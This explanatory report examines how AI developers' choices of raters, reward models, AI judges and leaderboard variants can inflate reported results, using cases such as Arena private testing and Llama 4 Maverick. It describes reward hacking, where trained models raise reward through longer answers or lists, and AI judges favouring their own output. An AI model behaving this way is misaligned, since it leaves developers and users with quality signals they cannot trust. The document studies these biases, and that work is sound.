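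Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff and set no cutoff beforehand. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, since heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. The average estimated productivity gain was 152%, down from 220% in the previous survey, while the median stayed at 100%. Anthropic noted that the estimates were lower than those from surveys of heavy users.

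At first, 11 of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, even with better tools. Three thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, and Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card describes no follow-up with the other 11 and gives the final result as 0 of 16.

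Asking people about inconsistent answers is reasonable, but asking only one side skews the result, just as rerunning only low benchmark scores does. Suppose a fifth of respondents would change their answer if asked again. Rechecking only the five would leave four on that side, on average. Rechecking all 16 would also move about two of the other 11 to that side, bringing it to about six.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked Anthropic about this while preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic replied that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold but "was clearly answering something different". METR therefore considered it inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It rated the selective follow-up itself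 as a minor issue. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

METR was more critical of the answer options because the lowest one covered any probability below 50%, so even 16 sincere answers of that kind would leave a lot of room for risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it relied substantially on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic called its own case more tenuous than for any previous model and published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

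### Signs of a shopped pool

Outsiders have reason to doubt a company's claim that people prefer its new model if the company doesn't say who those people were or how it found them. It is also a bad sign if the rater pool or the instructions changed between models, or if the raters in the final test also supplied training data. A reviewer inside the company can check whether the team rechecked only the raters' unfavorable answers or dropped raters soon after a disappointing result.

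All of these can have innocent causes, and filtering raters is often ordinary quality control. Hosking and colleagues used misplaced answers to check that people were reading. That check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, because an answer to a different question is wrong whichever model wrote it. A fair filter would remove the same people if they had preferred the other model. A filter is easier to defend if the team wrote down its rule before seeing any results and applied it without knowing which model each rater favored.

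A developer that keeps the ratings it discarded can also calculate the score with and without them. A higher score without them does not prove that the developer was shopping for favorable raters. If 20 of 100 raters click at random and the other 80 prefer the new model 60% of the time, the whole pool prefers it 58% of the time, and removing the random clickers correctly raises the figure to 60%. Removing 20 fact-checkers in the earlier example also produced a figure of 60%. Questions with known answers can distinguish the two cases, because the random clickers would get about half of them right, while the fact-checkers would do better than the raters who stayed.

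Judgments of tone and taste can't be checked against an answer key. A developer can instead ask raters it did not screen to judge the same answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Preferably, these raters should come from a different vendor. If they like the model much less, the developer has to explain why its own raters are better judges, without relying on the fact that they liked the model.

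## Choosing which reward model to keep

A team training a reward model usually ends up with several. Training starts from random values, so rerunning it on the same ratings with a different seed (the number that determines those values) produces a slightly different reward model. The team may also try other ratings, build on a larger language model, or retrain when new ratings come in.

A developer can compare candidate reward models by their accuracy on held-out ratings, their rank on a public benchmark, or the quality of a language model trained against each one. The last method comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know, but it is the most expensive and requires another judge to evaluate the trained model.

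### Accuracy on held-out ratings

Checking a reward model against ratings kept out of its training takes little effort and catches failed training runs. But those ratings usually come from the same raters as the training data, so a reward model also scores higher when it reproduces those raters' mistakes.

Accuracy also barely distinguishes good candidates from one another. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, then trained five reward models from each. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the smallest size agreed with raters 65.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. By the formula for the best of several, a team that kept the most accurate of the 25 should expect it to beat the average by about 0.6 points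 even if the differences were pure luck.

The choice of reward model still mattered a lot. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their scores diverged further as RLHF went on, because training produced answers unlike the ones that had been rated. Held-out accuracy measures a reward model only on the kind of answer that the earlier model wrote.

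Another weakness is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. Its measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

### How overoptimization works

Overoptimization means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring it requires knowing the real quality throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (OpenAI, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000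 of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, it does. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

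$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy stops being a useful guide. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-*n* and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

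With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-*n*, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers, and the gain there is 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, even though the proxy gives the chosen answer a higher score. A developer that watched only the proxy would think the larger search had produced a better answer. The OpenAI researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

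Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell later and more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. It worked like stopping training early, in that the gold score at any given distance from the starting point was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

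*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A developer therefore can't avoid overoptimization by dropping the reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the gain in real quality from $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$, cannot exceed

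$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the training effort or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain for each amount of data closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxies $\log M$ fitted about as well. Data helps slowly on this account, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

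If a team trains equally hard against two reward models, the one trained on less data may already be past its peak while the other is still improving, so the team needs to see the whole curve for each. Aouad and colleagues could find each peak from the gold score, but a developer has only whatever judge it has set aside for the purpose.

### Combining several reward models

Instead of keeping one candidate, a team can use several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five that differed only in the seed of their final training. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

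$$R = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

An invented example with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$ shows the difference:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, and one reward model overrates it | 5, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bad, and all three overrate it | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

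The average still ranks the bad answer above the good one when a single reward model is badly wrong. The other two rules correct that mistake, but no rule helps when all three reward models are wrong.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model and, in some runs, flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-*n* sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

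Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on real human ratings. They found that reward models from the same pretraining run make similar mistakes, so varying the pretraining seed works better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. In best-of-*n* sampling on the Reddit task, answers chosen with a single large reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Varying the pretraining seed is expensive because the team has to pretrain a language model for every member.

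Even these ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in a list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the ratings data. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained a model for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting them wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but on answers very unlike that data they can all extend the same pattern wrongly, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

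The choice of final judge also affected how much overoptimization was visible. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained models with a larger reward model fitted to the same ratings, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen them. They found more overoptimization with PaLM 2.

### Repeating RLHF with fresh ratings

Developers often run RLHF in rounds, in which they collect ratings of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimization shrank over four rounds, even though each round could have added new errors to the old ones and moved the model further from what people want.

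In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. After one round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances however the researchers reused the ratings, as long as each round restarted from the original model.

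The improvement makes sense because each new set of ratings covers answers written by the latest language model. Answers that exploit a weakness in the old reward model get lower ratings, so the next reward model scores them lower. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, by which time the proxy and gold scores were much closer and there was less left to correct. A small amount of overoptimization remained under every design. The average scores understated it, since the full distributions of proxy and gold scores still diverged when the language model moved far from its starting point.

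Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying work over from earlier rounds:

- **Ratings.** Training each reward model on all the ratings so far worked best. Using only the newest ratings, or a fixed-size sample from every round, worked less well but still clearly beat a single round.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the parameters of the old and new reward models added little over using the newest alone. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling all the ratings.
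- **Starting point.** Restarting every round from the model as it was before any RLHF was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its result gave steady improvement, but could not rescue the worst runs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimated that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. The estimate assumes that every round continues from the previous one and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Wolf and colleagues' experiment qualifies this estimate, because continuing from the previous round was the least reliable way to start a new one.

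Their findings are strong evidence that repeated optimization doesn't have to push a model further from real quality each time. With fresh ratings and regular restarts, the process partly corrected itself. However, the models were small, and the gold reward model stayed the same throughout and was correct by definition. A developer gets the same correction only if its raters notice the faults the latest model has picked up. If they don't, further rounds will make the reward model better at reproducing the raters' oversights. Also, nobody in the experiment replaced the gold reward model with one that gave more favorable results.

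### What benchmark rank predicts

A team without the money for trial runs can compare public reward models by their benchmark scores. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. It soon became a poor guide to choosing among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among these models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

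*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less strongly for other groups' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

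The new score predicts results better for some uses of a reward model than for others. Across 113 reward models, it correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-*n* sampling. When Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the score helped only to identify the weakest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, provided they suited the model being trained.

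Some of the top-scoring reward models did not suit the language model being trained. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model, or had been trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-ranking reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

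Newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results more directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the trained model's quality than other benchmarks' scores do. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out a reason before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone predicted training results weakly, but a score that also required a sound reason correlated with them at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, will reward the wrong thing once training changes the answers.

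### Judging by the model that comes out

Developers can train a language model against each candidate reward model instead of predicting which will work best, but their choice then depends on who or what judges the results. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained the same language model separately against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI model grades answers to open-ended requests. Training with the largest reward model gave the best results. The language model trained with the smallest scored much higher on the ordinary measure than on a version that adjusts for style, and training records showed that it had been raising its reward by writing longer answers.

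A team that looked only at the ordinary score could have chosen badly. In one comparison with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, adding a technique for stabilizing training raised the ordinary score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the adjusted score from 46.6 to 45.8. Northlake took a similar risk when it kept the reward model whose results vendor A's raters preferred. If both reward models had also been trained on A's ratings, the comparison would favor the one that had learned those raters' weaknesses better.

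Many AI judges are also biased toward answers from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. When it compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families showed a bias of between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. When it instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

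Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is easier for them to predict. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes it. They also found that changing which families were on a panel of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a balanced panel. A developer could therefore improve its results considerably by choosing the panel after seeing them.

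AI judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked AI judges whether code would pass specific tests, a question a computer could check. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to approve failing code if the code was its own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. On a test of following instructions, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

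Hiding the author's name doesn't help much either. In another medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding it removed only about 8% of the bias. One Qwen model's answers came first in less than 1% of the judgments, but as a judge, that model still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Self-preference bias varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality and found that some models favor their own answers while others mark them down. More capable models were not reliably fairer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Developers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount, so they have to test each judge on the task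 they use it for.

Malik and colleagues' results give developers a good reason to train with a reward model from the same family as the language model, but a judge from that family is a poor choice for checking the outcome. Developers can use a judge from a different family for the check.

### Signs of a bad choice and a safer procedure

The clearest warning that a language model is exploiting its reward model is a reward that keeps rising while a held-out judge's scores stay flat or fall. A team can also watch simple features of the answers, such as length, lists and copied text. If these move far outside the range in the answers that people rated, the language model is probably exploiting the reward model. Growing disagreement between reward models from different pretraining runs is also a bad sign, though agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An outsider who sees only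 the finished model should ask how many reward models the team tried, and whether the judge used to pick the winning reward model shares raters or a model family with that reward model.

A safer way to choose would be:

1. Before training, the team records its candidates and the rule for choosing between them. It keeps the results of those it drops.
2. It uses held-out accuracy and benchmark scores to remove weak candidates, and ignores small differences among the rest.
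3. It trains its own language model against each remaining candidate and saves versions along the way, so that it can compare whole curves. Best-of-*n* trials are cheaper, but they can miss a mismatch between the reward model and the language model.
4. It compares the saved versions using raters who supplied none of the training data, or AI judges from several other families, and adjusts for length and format. If candidates come out about equal, it can train against the lowest of their scores instead of picking a winner.
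5. It tests the chosen model on fresh prompts with a judge that had no part in the choice, and reports that result.
6. For the next round, it collects ratings of the new model's answers, adds them to all the earlier ones and restarts from the model as it was before RLHF.

Training against several candidate reward models can be too expensive for a small team. The team can still save checkpoints from a single run and use a held-out judge's scores to choose where to stop.

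## Choosing which version to enter on a leaderboard

A developer can have its own raters and AI judges compare the variants of a new model, or it can let the public vote on them. Arena, the best-known site for this, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

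### How votes become scores

Arena reveals the names of the two models only after a visitor has voted, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not affect the rankings. This makes it harder for visitors to favor a company they like.

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model could rise by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. Here each language model has one score, and on Arena's scale the probability that model A beats model B is

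$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

Arena picks the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A beats model B in 60% of their battles and B beats model C in 60% of theirs, A's score is about 70 points above B's and 141 above C's. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared.

A model that leads another by 10 points should win about 51% of their battles. A lead of 38 points corresponds to 55%, and a lead of 100 points to 64%. Users would hardly notice the smaller differences, but many models have similar scores, so a few extra points can move a model up several places.

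The scores are reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of how the models compare. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks changing over time. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking changed, because that model's old battles still counted even though the mix of tasks had since changed. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models they studied had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

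### Testing variants before release

Developers can also put unreleased models on the site under code names. Under its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, kept such a model on the site until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. LMSYS then sent the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, but did not make the result public.

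These tests became a large part of the site's work. By April 2025, LMArena's own count was more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests. That summer, visitors tried a model called "Nano-Banana", which turned out to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Private testing lets a developer see how people react to a model on requests its own staff would not have thought of, and drop a bad version before anyone depends on it. The anonymous label also keeps the developer's reputation from affecting the votes. But if the developer tests several variants and releases the one with the most favorable votes, those votes overstate how good that variant is.

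Northlake, the invented company with eight variants, avoided part of this problem. It used in-house scores to pick one variant and sent only that one to the leaderboard, so any luck in the in-house tests did not carry over to the public votes. If it had sent all eight and released the winner, it would have selected for luck in the same votes that produced its public score.

### Who was testing, and how much

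*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is the most detailed study of private testing on the site. It covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles came from Arena's published data, which leaves out private tests. To find those, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if the model consistently named that company.

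"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. All of Meta's were active in March, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. These figures are estimates because they rely on models to identify their makers, which models can get wrong. The count also covered only three months, ending just before a big Meta launch, so it provides little evidence of how much Meta usually tests or how it compares with companies that had no launch coming up.

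Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it on the 21st. The researchers doubt that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel.

Eight of the 13 researchers had a stake in the result because they worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere enters its own models on Arena. The other five worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers disclosed the connection to Cohere and said that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. The connection does not make their counts wrong, and Arena had an equally obvious interest in defending its leaderboard.

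In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the description of private testing as an "unstated policy", because its rules had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version would state explicitly that providers could test several variants. The rules had therefore disclosed private testing, but had not spelled out that providers could run many tests at once.

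The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues argued that a company can use this option only if it knows about it, and they believed only some providers did. Cohere had submitted no private variants before it began its experiments for the study.

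### Two live experiments

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. The copies scored 1069 (±19/23) and 1052 (±21/22), and four other models ranked between them. LMArena gave slightly different figures, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), and pointed out that the intervals overlap.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can see both scores and publish the higher one benefits from this noise, as Singh and colleagues set out to show.

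The second experiment compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B on the leaderboard. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 (±29/25) and the other 1059 (±18/23), and nine other models scored between them.

This 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the two versions probably differ in how much Arena's users like them. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 72 points. We also cannot infer from one pair from one company how much other developers' variants differ.

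### Reconciling 11 points with 50 or 100

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer with many variants whose true scores averaged 1200, but they give two different results in the same version of the paper. In the summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the detailed account, testing 20 raises it by about 50. More variants cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. The abstract of the version presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives no figure for the simulated gain and no longer names the company that tested 27 variants.

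LMArena called the 100-point figure meaningless for its leaderboard because the original plot showed only the highest of several random draws from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive.

These numbers differ mainly because they answer different questions. When two models are about equal, each vote is close to a coin toss, and the standard error of a score after $n$ votes is roughly

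$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This estimate treats the opponents' scores as known and ignores ties. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. Multiplying it by 2.25, the factor for the best of 50 variants, gives a gain of about 14 points if the variants are identical. If 30% of votes were ties, each counted as half a win, the gain would fall to about 12 points, close to LMArena's 11.

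The larger gains require variants that differ in quality, not just by chance. Choosing the best of 20 variants gains 50 points if their observed scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and chance explains little of that spread. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65, which would be a large spread for late versions of one model.

The table applies the same formula to two cases, with 3,000 votes per variant. The earlier worked example, in which real differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, falls between them. The first number is the winner's expected lead over the average variant, in points. The number in brackets is the lead that would remain if the winner were rescored using unlimited new votes.

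| Variants tested | Identical variants | Real differences with a standard deviation of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (0) | 41 (39) |
| 20 | 12 (0) | 50 (47) |
| 27 | 13 (0) | 53 (50) |
| 50 | 14 (0) | 60 (57) |

LMArena's reply is correct as far as luck is concerned, because new votes remove it. How quickly they remove it depends on whether Arena also keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the luck remains, so the 14-point gain from testing 50 identical variants falls to about 9 points. After 27,000 new votes, the gain falls to 1.4 points. If Arena counted only the new votes, the luck would disappear immediately, but the score would be noisy at first.

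New votes do not remove the real differences between variants. LMArena welcomes these differences, arguing that any sizable gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is a fair defense of private testing as product development, but a weaker defense of the ranking, which compares companies that tested 27 variants with companies that tested one. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a company with worse models on average overtook a company with better ones by testing several and releasing the best. The ranking would still help customers choose between the two released models, but it would mislead anyone using it to judge which company is better at building models.

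### What a higher score is worth elsewhere

LMArena's defense also assumes that a model its users prefer is better in general. But one variant may outscore another partly because it suits those users' tastes.

According to Singh and colleagues, Arena's users are more likely than other AI users to be software developers. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents. Its users also change over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A company choosing a model to review contracts learns less from a model's lead on Arena than a company building a general chatbot does.

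A developer can also train for these tastes, and Singh and colleagues tested how much that might help. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark built from difficult requests by Arena users.

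| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate rose by 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains from training on Arena data are specific to Arena.

LMArena objected that the experiment did not involve Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and a model trained on similar prompts could improve more on ArenaHard than with human voters. The 112% increase, from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent, would equal about 205 Arena points if people voted like GPT-4o,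 but nobody has shown that they would. The 112% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what a developer could gain on Arena.

Flat MMLU scores don't prove that the improvement was superficial, because a model can become better at open-ended conversation without learning any more facts for an exam. Still, the experiment shows that a large gain on one evaluation can come with no gain on another. To find out whether the Arena gain reflects better answers, a developer could ask people who have never used Arena to compare the three versions on their own requests.

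Private testing also supplies some of the data for such training, because developers receive conversations with their models. Going from one variant to three raised Cohere's share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. LMArena said their paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% of the leaderboard by its count and 8.9% by the paper's. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper's 8.9% includes only models whose makers release training data or code as well as weights, and adding other models with downloadable weights raises its total to 38.6%.

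### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it took second place on Arena. That version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one that people could download.

After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and announced that it would add the downloadable version. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from providers, and that Arena would update its rules.

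Entering a different model from the one released goes further than choosing the best of several variants. A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the winner has an inflated score, but its customers get the model that earned it. People who downloaded Maverick did not get the model Meta had entered, so they could learn little about their own model from its second place. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and Meta may have believed that the label was enough, but few readers of a ranking would have guessed that it meant a version tuned for voters.

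Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later suggested that the problem was not limited to Arena. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview published in January 2026 in which he said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His senior position at Meta gives the remark some weight, but the quoted words don't identify the models or benchmarks, so they don't show how much any particular score gained.

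Using a different model for each benchmark produces a set of results that no single model achieved. Suppose a developer has one variant that scores 80 on conversation and 60 on mathematics, and another that scores 65 and 75. Each averages 70. If the developer reports the better score on each test under one name, the average becomes 77.5. Each score is accurate for one of the variants, but rerunning both tests on the released model would expose the problem.

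### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to label a winning model's score provisional if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. This rule would still have let many providers pick their best variant without a label, since testing ten variants would not have triggered it. With 2,000 votes each, the best of ten identical variants gains about 12 points by chance.

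By April 2026, Arena had broadened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model first tested in private had a preliminary score until it collected "enough" new votes after release, regardless of the number of variants. Arena did not specify how many votes were enough. It set a minimum of 1,000 votes for a rating to settle, but the standard error at that level is still about 11 points.

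Arena also addressed the Maverick problem, at least for models it lists before their general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and make that model public within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider cannot stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

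In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models and committed LMArena to releasing all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 1, so that anyone could reproduce the leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena was promising only "a fraction" of its data. Outsiders can still run the published code on that fraction, but they cannot check the full ranking.

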